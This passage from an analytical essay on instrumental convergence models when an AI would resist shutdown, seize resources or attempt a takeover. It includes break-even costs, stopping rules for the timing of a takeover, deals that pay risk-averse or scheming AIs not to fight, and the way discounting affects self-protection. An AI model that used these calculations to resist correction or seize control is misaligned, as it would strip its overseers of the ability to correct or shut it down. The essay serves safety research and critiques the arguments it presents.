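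Even an agent that seeks power may stop well short of disempowering humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem applies only if the agent would gain more from the resources than it would lose by what happens to the people who need them. It doesn't apply to an agent with a large enough Δu for the inhabited region, however useful the resources are.

### Which biases does Gallow find?

Gallow starts by assuming that we know nothing about what a superintelligence called Sia wants. Sia assigns a value to each possible world, meaning a complete way things could turn out, and these values are random and independent of one another. If two plans have different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if only one of them keeps her alive.

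With three or more plans, some can be more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds a bias towards plans that leave less to chance. A plan with a certain outcome has the value of one world, which may be very high or very low. A plan that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability has the average of their values, which is usually closer to the middle. If the values follow a normal distribution, the value of the certain plan has twice the spread, so that plan is more likely to be the best and also more likely to be the worst.

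Gallow also derives a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes, offered one a day. If she values them independently, the first has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits on day one.

But he denies that these biases amount to a general tendency to survive or acquire resources. In one of his cases, Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she can play at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, ten of which begin with pulling the trigger. If all eleven are equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 91% chance that she pulls it.

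This result depends on treating "safe after no rounds" and "safe after three rounds" as worlds with unrelated values. A chess robot that cares only about its games would value them almost equally, and each round would only add a risk of never playing again. Gallow doesn't assume such a goal because real agents can also care about how they reach an outcome. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi, for example, might not want to stop calculating to conquer anyone. Still, most goals people would actually give a machine treat many worlds as similar, and survival is usually more valuable for those goals than it is for Sia's.

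Gallow's claim that two plans are equally likely to be preferred still allows convergence on a first step. A plan that begins by improving technology might be no more likely to beat any particular rival plan. But if the improvement makes a million further plans possible, the best plan of all may well begin with it. In a discussion of his draft, Gallow said he wanted to prove things about every decision problem, not about one particular model. The drawback of this generality is that real agents face particular problems. In some of them, technology opens up many options, and in others, its unpredictable effects deter Sia.

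Sharadin (2024) argues that two philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal both undermine the thesis's worrying conclusions.

### Must an agent keep its goal?

Goal preservation is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow largely accepts. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or change her desires so that she will take the first prize. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever of two possible worlds she now prefers, while changing them leads to only one possible world. If the values she now assigns to all three worlds are independent, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

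In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Their case against goal preservation is that an agent can drop its goal without failing at means-rationality.

Whether a chess robot would resist a change of goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it expects to win ten games a year for a century, and someone offers to turn it into a checkers player after the first year. If it judges the whole century by its present goal, accepting would reduce its total from 1,000 wins to 10, so it refuses. If it judges each year by the goal it will have that year, it has no such reason to refuse. According to one reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong, people will probably build agents that judge the future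 by their present goal, because humans roughly do this and current AIs seem to do it a bit too. According to another reply, the dispute is largely about words, and the agents to fear are those that want something in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder.

### Survival, resources and timing

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the most general formal argument that agents would favor survival. Tarsney treats each plan as a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. A dead agent can no longer act, so it has only one lottery. If a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, survival keeps it available and usually adds others. An agent with a randomly chosen utility function is then more likely to choose survival than death.

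In many cases, the agent would accept some risk to survive. Suppose it can achieve an expected utility of 0.9 if it lives and 0.5 if it dies, and the only way to live is to risk an outcome worth 0. It should accept a risk of up to 44%. The argument assumes that a living agent can do nothing without setting back its goal. That assumption fails if criminals might capture the agent and use it against its goal, or if the agent cares about obeying an order to shut down.

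The case for resources needs more assumptions. Tarsney proves that if extra energy improves an agent's prospects whatever it wants, then every agent with any preferences would choose to have it, other things being equal. He admits that this is quite an idealisation. Most real choices expand some options and close off others. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

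Which of two machines gives an agent more power can depend on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first machine lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first machine, which guarantees it a good outcome, over the second, which gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second machine, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

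The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get close to absolute power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would then favour taking that power, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world of many strong agents, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza together all have absolute power over the pizza, because each would go along with whatever toppings any of the others suggested.

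The theorems offer hardly any support for an early resource grab. Patience can make it worthwhile to invest before pursuing a goal, as in the example of the lobby, but that doesn't mean the agent should immediately take everything it can reach. The bias towards keeping options open can even favour delay. Sia waits on day one because she can still take the later prizes, and an agent that could take over the world now or next year might wait for the same reason, since a takeover may be impossible to undo. Sia would have a reason to hurry if a rival might take the prizes first, or if she might not live until the tenth day. Tarsney's decision trees can include such possibilities, but his results don't give their probabilities.

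## When does seizing resources now beat waiting?

An agent that would benefit from more energy or hardware still has to decide when to take it. Omohundro gives two reasons to take resources quickly: the agent can use them for longer, and it gains a first-mover advantage by keeping others from using them. For the second reason, he also expects systems to try to be the first to explore any new region.

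The value of longer use depends on what the agent does with the resource. Suppose the chess robot will play for a hundred years, and a power station would let it win ten more games a year. Taking the station today adds 1,000 wins and taking it next year adds 990, so waiting a year loses 1% of the extra wins. The robot loses more by waiting if it can use the station's output to build further stations. If its stock of stations grows by 10% a year, starting a year late leaves it with about 9% fewer for as long as the growth lasts. But growth stops once the robot runs out of material it can reach, and a late starter then catches up, having lost only about a year of play with the full number of stations.

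The first-mover advantage depends on whether anyone else wants the station. If there is a 20% chance that a rival will take it for good within the year, the robot loses a fifth of the station's expected value by waiting, which is twenty times what it loses by not using the station for that year. A 20% chance that someone will unplug the robot this year is a less direct reason to hurry, because seizing the station protects the robot only if it makes the robot harder to unplug. Otherwise, the robot only gets a few extra wins out of the station before someone unplugs it.

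### What waiting can buy

An agent that is still improving may fail today at something it could do easily next year. By waiting, it may also learn whether the thing is worth doing. Suppose seizing a factory has a 60% chance of gaining the robot 100 wins and a 40% chance of losing it 100, because the owners' goodwill was worth more than their machines. Seizing the factory now gains 20 wins on average. If the robot could find out within a year which outcome to expect, it could wait and seize the factory only if doing so would gain wins, for an average of 60. It should wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is more than two-thirds.

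Waiting is valuable here because the seizure is irreversible. If the robot could hand the factory back and be on good terms with the owners again, it could try seizing the factory and see what happened.

Waiting also avoids provoking people who had no plans to unplug the robot until it took the local power station.

### A break-even cost for seizing control

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts some of these considerations into a simple model. An AI earns a reward r at every step while it is running. At each step, there is a chance p that people shut it down, after which it earns nothing. It can instead seize control at a one-time cost C, and nobody can ever shut it down afterward. With the discount factor γ, the two plans are worth:

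Staying put: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Seizing control: −C + γr / (1 − γ)

In the first formula, the AI gives each further step less weight because it comes later and because the AI may not be running by then. In the second, only the delay reduces the weight, but the AI loses C and gets no reward for the step in which it acts.

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, staying put is worth about 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so seizing control is better if C is below about 48.75. This AI would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk per step, because the risk roughly halves the value of its future.

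The result is very sensitive to p. Keeping r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the same formulas give:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of staying put | Highest cost worth paying to seize control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |

An AI has little reason to fight if it feels safe, but it would accept almost any loss to fight if it expects people to shut it down soon. Seizing control is also worthwhile only if the AI is patient. Saklakov shows that even if the AI loses only one step of reward by seizing control, its discount factor γ must be above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), where p is the chance of shutdown at each step. For a 1% chance, that threshold is about 0.91.

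Saklakov also makes the broader claim that for almost all reward functions, a misaligned AI's best plan is to seize control eventually. He bases this on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, but they proved only that avoiding shutdown is optimal at least as often as accepting it. The claim also contradicts his own formula, in which the patient AI facing a 1% risk does better by never seizing control when the cost is 50.

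### Why the model says "now or never"

In this model, the AI should either seize control at the first step or never. If it is still running after ten steps, it faces the same p, the same C and the same endless future as at the start, so whatever was best then is still best. Saklakov assumes that C is fixed and that an attempt always succeeds. He acknowledges in a footnote that things would be more complicated if waiting lowered C or made an attempt more likely to succeed.

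The second assumption matters a lot. Suppose an attempt uses up no resources but ends the AI if it fails. With the same numbers, the attempt is worth 99 times its chance of success, so the AI prefers it to staying put only if that chance is at least about 51%.

Saklakov then lets people respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down first, with both sides knowing each other's incentives. If the AI would lose by seizing control, peace can be stable. If it would gain or break even, people expect an attack and shut it down first. The AI expects this, so it has no reason to cooperate. He adds that people who merely suspect an AI may also shut it down first, even if it never wanted to fight.

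This part of the argument doesn't fit well with the rest, because if people can shut the AI down before it acts, its success isn't certain and the formula overstates what it gains by trying. But the game shows that fear of resistance can either restrain an AI or push it to act. An AI that people currently trust has a reason to avoid raising p from 1% to 10%. Once it thinks p has risen to 10% anyway, it has less to lose, and the most it would give up rises from about 49 to about 90.

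### When the chance of success is rising

Suppose instead that an agent gets better at taking control over time. Let q(t) be its chance of success if it acts at time t. Success is worth a fixed amount V from that moment on, failure is worth nothing, and the agent gets nothing while it waits. An attempt at time t is then worth

q(t) × V × e^(−(ρ + h)t)

today, where ρ is the pure discount rate and h is the hazard rate. Only their sum matters here.

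Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success by a proportion q′/q per year, where q′ is the rate at which q is rising. It also lowers the value of the attempt by a proportion ρ + h per year. If q′/q starts higher and steadily falls, the agent should wait until the two are equal:

q′(t)/q(t) = ρ + h

For example, let q(t) = 1 − 0.5e^(−t/2), with t in years. The agent starts with a 50% chance of success, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly toward 100%.

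| ρ + h per year | When the agent acts | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | After 6.5 years | 98% |
| 5% | After 3.4 years | 91% |
| 10% | After 2.2 years | 83% |
| 30% | After 0.6 years | 63% |
| 50% or more | At once | 50% |

An agent with a 50% chance of winning now will wait for years if it is in little danger, but will seize resources at those odds if it is in great danger. The agent's goal is the same in every row.

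The agent's chance of beating its opponents, q, depends on their progress as well as its own. If people's defences or a rival's abilities improve faster than the agent does, q falls and the agent gains nothing by waiting, so it should act at once if it is ever going to act. But the agent may do better to wait if it expects a breakthrough. Suppose its chance stays at 30% for two years and then jumps to 90%. Even at a combined rate ρ + h of 30% a year, it should wait, because a 90% chance in two years is worth as much as a 49% chance today. The rule q′/q = ρ + h fails here because q doesn't rise during the first two years.

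The agent may also do useful work while it waits. Suppose ρ + h is 5% a year, and each year of peaceful work is worth 2% of V. The agent then waits about 4.4 years instead of 3.4. If a year of peaceful work is worth 5% of V, the agent never seizes resources, because working peacefully forever is worth as much as certain success. So what the agent would get by cooperating can determine whether it seizes anything at all.

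### What would the agent get by cooperating?

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives are less dangerous when an AI could plausibly threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of succeeding. A lower chance of success gives the AI less reason to attack instead of cooperating. To predict what it would do, we have to compare the expected utility of cooperation with the utilities of a successful attack and a failed one.

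*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon based on joint work with Shulman, uses the example of a young AI in a box. If the AI tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward. Suppose the universe has a utility of 1 and shutdown a utility of 0. The AI should then cooperate if the reward is certain and has a utility above 0.8.

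Whether a modest reward could be worth that much depends on how the AI's utility rises with resources. Suppose cooperation would secure a quarter of all resources. If the AI's utility is linear in resources, that quarter is worth 0.25, so the AI gambles on taking everything if its chance of success is above 25%. If the AI is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share, the quarter is worth 0.5, so it gambles only if its chance is above 50%.

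| Guaranteed share | A linear agent gambles above | A square-root agent gambles above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 81% | 81% | 90% |

Square-root utility makes a weak agent much less inclined to seize resources, but it barely affects a strong one. An agent with a 90% chance of success would still want more than four fifths of everything in exchange for not trying.

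An agent with an easily satisfied goal will accept a deal for far fewer resources. Salamon imagines AIs that want as many copies as possible of some genome, up to a limit n. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make n copies, such an AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of the whole universe. The AI prefers the gamble if making n copies would take the whole universe.

She suggests that when n is larger still, the AI may care mostly about a tiny chance, say 10⁻²⁰, that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources than the visible universe contains. Its best use of matter would then be physics experiments, and a trillion times as much matter probably wouldn't make a discovery a trillion times as likely. So even an AI that wants enormous amounts of resources might be fairly risk-averse about ordinary ones. This argument depends on a guess about how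 the chance of a discovery grows with the amount of matter used in experiments.

### Paying an AI not to fight

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse deliberately, so that people could afford to pay any that turn out misaligned. Their running example has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, and it has already reached 0.98 at $394. Everything else in the universe adds only another 0.02.

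Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and gets nothing if the rebellion fails. If it were certain that people would pay it for cooperating, an offer of a little over $69 would be enough to make it cooperate. If it thought there was only a 51% chance of being paid, the offer would have to be about $394. At 49%, no offer would be enough, because even an infinite payment would have an expected value of only 0.49, compared with 0.5 for rebelling.

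For AIs like this one, a credible offer therefore matters more than a generous one. Thornley and MacAskill estimate that $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year. They recommend paying much more than the minimum, partly because people may misjudge how risk-averse the AI is. An AI whose risk aversion is 10,000 times weaker would need about $3.94 million, which could still be a low price for a superintelligence's work.

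Too much risk aversion can make an AI more willing to steal. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51% chance of being paid $394 with a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. Their example AI would cooperate for the chance of payment, but a much more risk-averse one would steal the $10, because $10 already gives it nearly all the utility it could ever have. Such an AI wouldn't gamble on taking over the world, but it might take small things early and often, whenever it was almost sure to succeed.

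They also consider an AI that cares only about human welfare and is extremely averse to bad outcomes. Such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something even worse. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

Developers would first have to make the AI risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that character training can do this, and that it also changes other behavior relevant to safety. Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so its caution about small bets has to carry over to a vastly larger one. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but they concede that this still leaves a huge gap.

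A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Risk-Averse AIs* objects that if we knew how to give a superintelligence a particular attitude to risk, we would probably also know how to stop it from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips. The reply is only that the chances of success are good enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Thornley and MacAskill have reason to think risk aversion is the easier target, because it is simple to check whether an AI chose the right bet, and many different goals are compatible with choosing it. The objection still seems strong for a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any system people had tested the training on.

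### A satisfied agent can still want more security

An agent that has enough resources may still worry about losing them. Suppose it gets full utility from keeping just a hundredth of the world's resources. If it cooperates, there is a 60% chance that people let it keep that share. If it tries to take over, there is a 70% chance that it succeeds and secures its share. It should attempt the takeover, even though the other 99% is useful to it only as protection. Offering it a larger share would not change this unless the offer also made its share more secure.

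Even a very generous deal is worth less to an AI that doubts people will keep it. Salamon points out that people could deliberately break a promise, or that human society could be too unstable to keep one. She thinks small promises that people can fulfil quickly are more trustworthy. She also thinks trade works with AIs of intermediate power, which are more likely to get what they were promised than to escape. A very weak AI isn't dangerous, and a very powerful one is more confident of escaping than of people keeping their promise.

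A shortage of resources can also undo risk aversion. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that when an agent has to stop once its resources run out, the pressure to survive can make it either more cautious or more willing to gamble. For example, an agent with 6 units of energy that needs 10 to get through the winter would prefer a 30% chance of 5 more units to a guaranteed 2, because 8 units wouldn't be enough to survive and 11 would. Similarly, a guaranteed offer is no help to an AI trying to survive if accepting it still leads to certain shutdown.

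As the agent grows stronger, it may also come to want to break a deal that both sides liked when they made it, unless the deal limits the growth of its power or something else binds it. If the agent whose chance of success starts at 50% and rises over time has square-root utility, then at the start it values a guaranteed quarter of everything the same as a gamble on taking it all. After 3.4 years, its chance of success is 91%, and it would take a guaranteed share of about 83% to keep it from gambling. One solution is for the agent to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, as Bostrom's agent does, provided that people could tell it had really done so.

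An AI that grows stronger may also get better terms in a peaceful deal. In the bargaining model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, the agreement approaches the outcome the AI most prefers among those both sides would accept. An AI that expects to become stronger might therefore put off negotiating, just as it might put off fighting.

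Uncertainty about who will win is a reason to negotiate early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with two countries, each with a 50% chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and a 50% chance of ending up with 1. If utility is the logarithm of resources, the gamble is only as good as 100 guaranteed units, so both countries would much prefer an even split of 5,000 each. Once either is more than about 92% sure of winning, it prefers the gamble. The same reasoning applies to any two risk-averse parties. However, a party that becomes confident of winning after making an agreement has a strong reason to break it.

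### Replacement as a deadline

A misaligned AI may not have years to get stronger, because its developers may replace it with a newer model. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. If those successors have other goals, its influence ends when they take over its work, even if nobody deletes it.

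The agent with the rising chance of success has much more reason to hurry if it can't predict when it will be replaced than if it knows the date. Suppose that ρ + h is 5% a year from other causes and that being replaced is worth nothing to the agent. If it knows it will be replaced in exactly two years, it waits almost the full two years and acts with an 82% chance of success. If replacement could instead come at any moment, after two years on average, h in the stopping rule rises by 0.5 a year and the agent acts at once.

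But Redwood Research doesn't conclude that early AIs would try to seize power. In its fictional scenario, an AI in March 2028 wants to take over but never tries, because it judges that no opportunity is worth the risk. Its more capable successor, deployed that December, eventually does take over. A deadline makes an agent less willing to wait, but it doesn't improve an attempt's chance of success. A 1% chance of taking all the resources is better than getting nothing, but not better than a credible offer of 2% of them.

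The gain in safety might well justify that offer. Suppose a later AI has a 50% chance of taking over, and the early AI could help people reduce this to 10%, for instance by revealing its own misalignment and helping with safety research. In return for that 40-point reduction, people could promise the early AI 2% of future resources. If it believes the promise and has a 1% chance of taking over itself, it should accept even if it values resources linearly. If its utility grows with the square root of its resources, it should accept anything above 0.01%.

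The early AI could also hope that its successor will share its goals. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this, and the successor has a 50% chance of taking over. The early AI then has a 15% chance of getting what it wants by doing nothing, which beats both its own 1% chance and the 2% offer, so it has no reason to act before it is replaced. Redwood Research thinks this hope is often misplaced, since two misaligned AIs may well end up with different goals, and an AI that cares specifically about itself gains nothing if its successor takes over. It also doubts that the early AI could deliberately pass on its goals, given that its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted.

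In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, a commenter suggests varying the training data and its order between generations, so that misaligned AIs are less likely to share goals with their successors. If this cut the 30% chance to 3%, doing nothing would be worth only 1.5% to an early AI, and the offer of 2% would become attractive. But if nobody offered a credible deal, the same measure would also give the AI more reason to act on its own before it is replaced.

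A commenter on the Redwood Research blog doubts that AIs would expect their successors to disagree with them. An AI that is unsure of its own values might believe that misaligned AIs would come to similar values after enough reflection, as some people believe about humans. Another commenter worries that an early AI could exaggerate the threat from its successor to get better terms, and that people couldn't easily check.

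An AI that expects to be replaced also can't collect a payment due after it is gone. Redwood Research proposes donating the money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, with most of it held back until people can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. That requires the AI to trust people it may never deal with again. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, which would let the AI see the payment before it is replaced.

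## How does discounting the future change the argument?

An agent with ρ = 5% that faces no danger would time a takeover attempt exactly like a perfectly patient agent with h = 5%, because the stopping rule uses only the sum ρ + h. The two would behave differently in most other decisions, because an agent can reduce the danger it faces but has no comparable reason to reduce its own impatience.

### Why danger looks like impatience

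Under exponential discounting, an agent gives a reward t years away a weight of e^(−ρt). At a discount rate ρ of 5%, a chess win in ten years has about 61% of the weight of a win today, and a win in twenty years has about 37%. Each extra year of delay lowers the weight by the same proportion.

A constant hazard rate h shrinks the agent's chance of survival exponentially, just as discounting shrinks the value of a later reward. The probability that the agent is still running after t years is e^(−ht), so a reward that depends on its survival has an expected value of e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t). If it earns one unit a year for as long as it lasts, its whole future is worth 1/(ρ + h). In 1965, the economist Menahem Yaari used this method to add uncertain lifetimes to consumer theory. The blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) puts the idea simply: if you have only a 60% chance of receiving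 a reward, you should value the offer at 60% of the reward.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the same justification for geometric discounting, the version with separate time steps. An agent with discount factor γ acts as if it had a probability 1 − γ of dying at each step and did not care what happened after its death. A γ of 0.99 can therefore describe a slightly impatient agent that is certain to live forever, or a perfectly patient one with a 1% risk of death per step.

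This equivalence fails if the agent cares about what happens after its destruction. If it wants a bridge to stand, and engineers will keep maintaining the bridge, then losing the agent lowers the bridge's chance of standing only by the amount the agent was adding.

### Why an agent fights danger and keeps its impatience

Suppose the chess robot wins 100 games a year and could halve its hazard rate from 2% to 1%. The benefit depends heavily on ρ:

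| Pure discount rate ρ | Value of one win a year at h = 2% | Value at h = 1% | Wins out of 100 it would give up each year for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 1% | 33.3 | 50 | 33 |
| 5% | 14.3 | 16.7 | 14 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The defence doubles the value of a perfectly patient robot's future, and the robot would give up half its games for it. At a discount rate of ρ = 20%, the same defence adds less than 5%, because the robot cares very little about the years it would save. So the claim that a superintelligence would build very durable infrastructure depends on patience much more than the claim that it would prefer not to be shut down today does.

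Other dangers have an effect similar to discounting. If the perfectly patient robot faces a total hazard of 10% a year, removing one percentage point extends its expected life from 10 years to about 11. Removing the same point from a total of 2% extends it from 50 years to 100. An agent in a very dangerous world therefore gains little from removing any single danger, but each danger it removes increases the benefit of removing the next.

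The impatient robot would refuse to make itself patient, for the same reason that it would refuse to become a checkers player. Suppose it has ρ = 20% and h = 2%, and could rewrite its own code to set ρ to 0. After the rewrite, it would give up 40 wins a year to halve the hazard, since 60 wins a year for 100 years is more than 100 wins a year for 50. But it has to decide by its present preferences, under which its current future is worth about 455 wins and the future with 60 wins a year and better defences is worth about 286.

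In *Against Discount Rates*, Yudkowsky objects to a discount rate in people's pure preferences. He distinguishes this from a "pseudo-discount rate" that comes from things like inflation or catastrophes that might destroy resources.

Designers of machine learning systems often use a single number for both. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that the discount factor expresses an agent's time preferences, stands in for an unknown end date, and generally makes learning more stable. These uses can affect self-protection differently. Suppose a designer knows that a robot has a 2% yearly risk of destruction, and accounts for it by setting ρ to 2% instead of including the risk in the robot's model of the world. The robot will still give later wins the right weight, but it will put no effort into defences because its model contains nothing to guard against. If the designer puts the risk in the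 model instead, the robot has a reason to reduce it. Lattimore and Hutter mention an approach that drops discounting and relies on the environment to supply any risk of waiting. An agent built that way would have the strongest reason to make its environment safer.

### Impatience brings some actions forward and rules out others

An impatient agent wants its rewards sooner. It is also less willing to invest, because investing means giving something up now for a reward later. Suppose an agent can use one unit of resources now to get three units in 50 years. This is worthwhile only if 3e^(−50(ρ + h)) is more than 1, so ρ + h must be below about 2.2% a year. Even enormous returns don't help much if they take long enough:

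| Return on one unit | Delay | Worthwhile if ρ + h is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 1 year | 41% |
| 3 units | 50 years | 2.2% |
| 1,000 units | 500 years | 1.4% |
| 1 million units | 10,000 years | 0.14% |

A very high discount rate is one reason Bostrom gives why a singleton might never develop some technology, because it "strongly discourages investment". Such an agent may choose not to develop the technology even if nobody could stop it.

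Impatience can make an early resource grab more or less likely, depending on how soon the resources bring reward and what the agent has to give up first. Under the stopping rule described earlier, impatient agents act sooner because an attempt uses up nothing. In Saklakov's model, seizing control means losing some reward up front, so only a sufficiently patient AI would do it.

The two effects can appear in the same agent. Suppose an agent earns one unit a year by working peacefully. It can attempt a takeover once, and the attempt uses up five units. If it succeeds, it earns four units a year forever, and if it fails, it earns nothing from then on. As before, its chance of success starts at 50% and rises according to q(t) = 1 − 0.5e^(−t/2). The agent faces no danger while it waits, so only ρ matters.

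| Pure discount rate ρ | When the agent attempts a takeover | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | After 7.1 years | 99% |
| 5% | After 4.2 years | 94% |
| 20% | After 2.5 years | 86% |
| 50% | After 4.2 years | 94% |
| 60% or more | Never | None |

As the discount rate rises to about 20%, the agent acts sooner and accepts worse odds. Above that, the five units it must give up immediately start to matter more than the later gains, so it delays the attempt. At 60%, the agent would not give up five units even if success were certain. Making a patient agent somewhat less patient could therefore make it more dangerous, while making it extremely impatient would make it peaceful, at least in this example.

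### When the agent does not know how much danger it is in

These calculations assume that the agent knows its hazard rate. Suppose instead that it considers hazards of 0.1% and 10% a year equally likely. Its expected hazard starts at the average, 5.05%, and falls as the agent survives and grows more confident that the lower rate is the true one.

| Years survived | Probability that the hazard is 10% | Expected hazard per year |
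|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.17% |

If the agent used the average of 5.05% forever, it would put its chance of surviving 50 years at 8%. The correct figure is 48%, because it will very probably survive if it is in the safer world. Over 500 years, it would put its chance at about one in 90 billion, when the correct figure is 30%. Martin Weitzman made the corresponding point about uncertain interest rates in 1998, arguing that the lowest possible rate is the right one for the far-distant future.

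Uncertainty about danger thus makes the distant future matter much more than the average hazard suggests. It can also give even a perfectly patient agent good reason to build defences early. Suppose a shelter would cut the hazard from 10% to 0.1% a year if the agent is in the dangerous world, and would make no difference in the safe one. Building it at the start raises the agent's expected lifespan from 505 years to 1,000. If the agent has already survived for 50 years, building it adds only about seven years.

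This reasoning holds only if the hazard stays constant within each possible world. If new kinds of danger can appear, having survived the old ones is weaker evidence of safety. As with AIXI, the estimate also falls when an agent has survived only by luck.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used uncertain hazards to explain how people discount. A known, constant hazard would lead a risk-neutral person to discount exponentially. In experiments, people instead choose as if the hazard fell with increasing delay. Sozou assumed an exponential prior over hazard rates, meaning that low hazards are the most likely and higher ones are progressively less so. If the average of this distribution is k, the chance that a reward survives a delay of t is

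∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where λ runs over all the possible hazard rates. This is hyperbolic discounting. With k = 5% a year, a reward a century away keeps about 17% of its weight, compared with 0.7% under a known hazard of 5%.

### Agents that abandon their own plans

Many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter use this as an example of time inconsistency, where an agent's plans change merely because time passes. Hyperbolic discounting can cause it. For example, if a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + t), then $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55, so the person takes the $100.

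Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent only if the relative weights it gives to future dates never change as time passes. If the weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting meets this condition. The person above fails it because they restart the same discount curve from the current day each day. On day 0, they give day 31 97% of the weight of day 30, but by day 30 they give it only 50%.

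An agent that discounts because of an unknown but constant hazard doesn't have this problem, even if its curve is also hyperbolic. After surviving for 30 days, it has learned something about the hazard, so it continues along the old curve instead of starting again at the top. A falling discount rate makes an agent erratic if the rate falls with the delay, but not if it falls with what the agent has learned.

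A short horizon can even make an agent put off a reward forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At the first step, it plans to wait and take 2/3. At the second, the 3/4 comes within its horizon, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, and it never collects anything. An agent with geometric discounting and γ = 0.9 stops at the third step and collects 3/4, because the slightly larger reward at the fourth isn't worth another step's delay.

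An agent with a fixed end date, such as one that cares only about what happens before Friday, keeps the same plan all week. If it instead always cares about the next seven days, its deadline moves back each day, so its plan may change. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, yet serious inconsistency seems rare in them, presumably because few games have the kind of reward that causes it.

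Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows it will change its mind should treat its future selves as other players in a game. In one of their examples, the agent can take a reward now that it values at 8, or continue toward an outcome it values at 9. If it continues, its next self will prefer a different outcome, which the present self values at only 5, so it should take the 8. It would also give up as much as 1 unit of value to bind its next self to pursuing the outcome it values at 9.

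Inconsistent discounting gives an agent a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with rivals or shutdown. An agent that doesn't trust its later self to finish a power station might grab a smaller generator today. Such discounting is also an exception to the rule that an agent has no reason to change how it discounts, because an inconsistent agent may want to rewrite itself to stick to its present plan. A superintelligence able to do this might not stay inconsistent for long. Small inconsistencies matter much less, since Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent loses little if its discount weights shift only slightly from one step to the next. Rounding errors in geometric discounting would therefore not wreck its plans.

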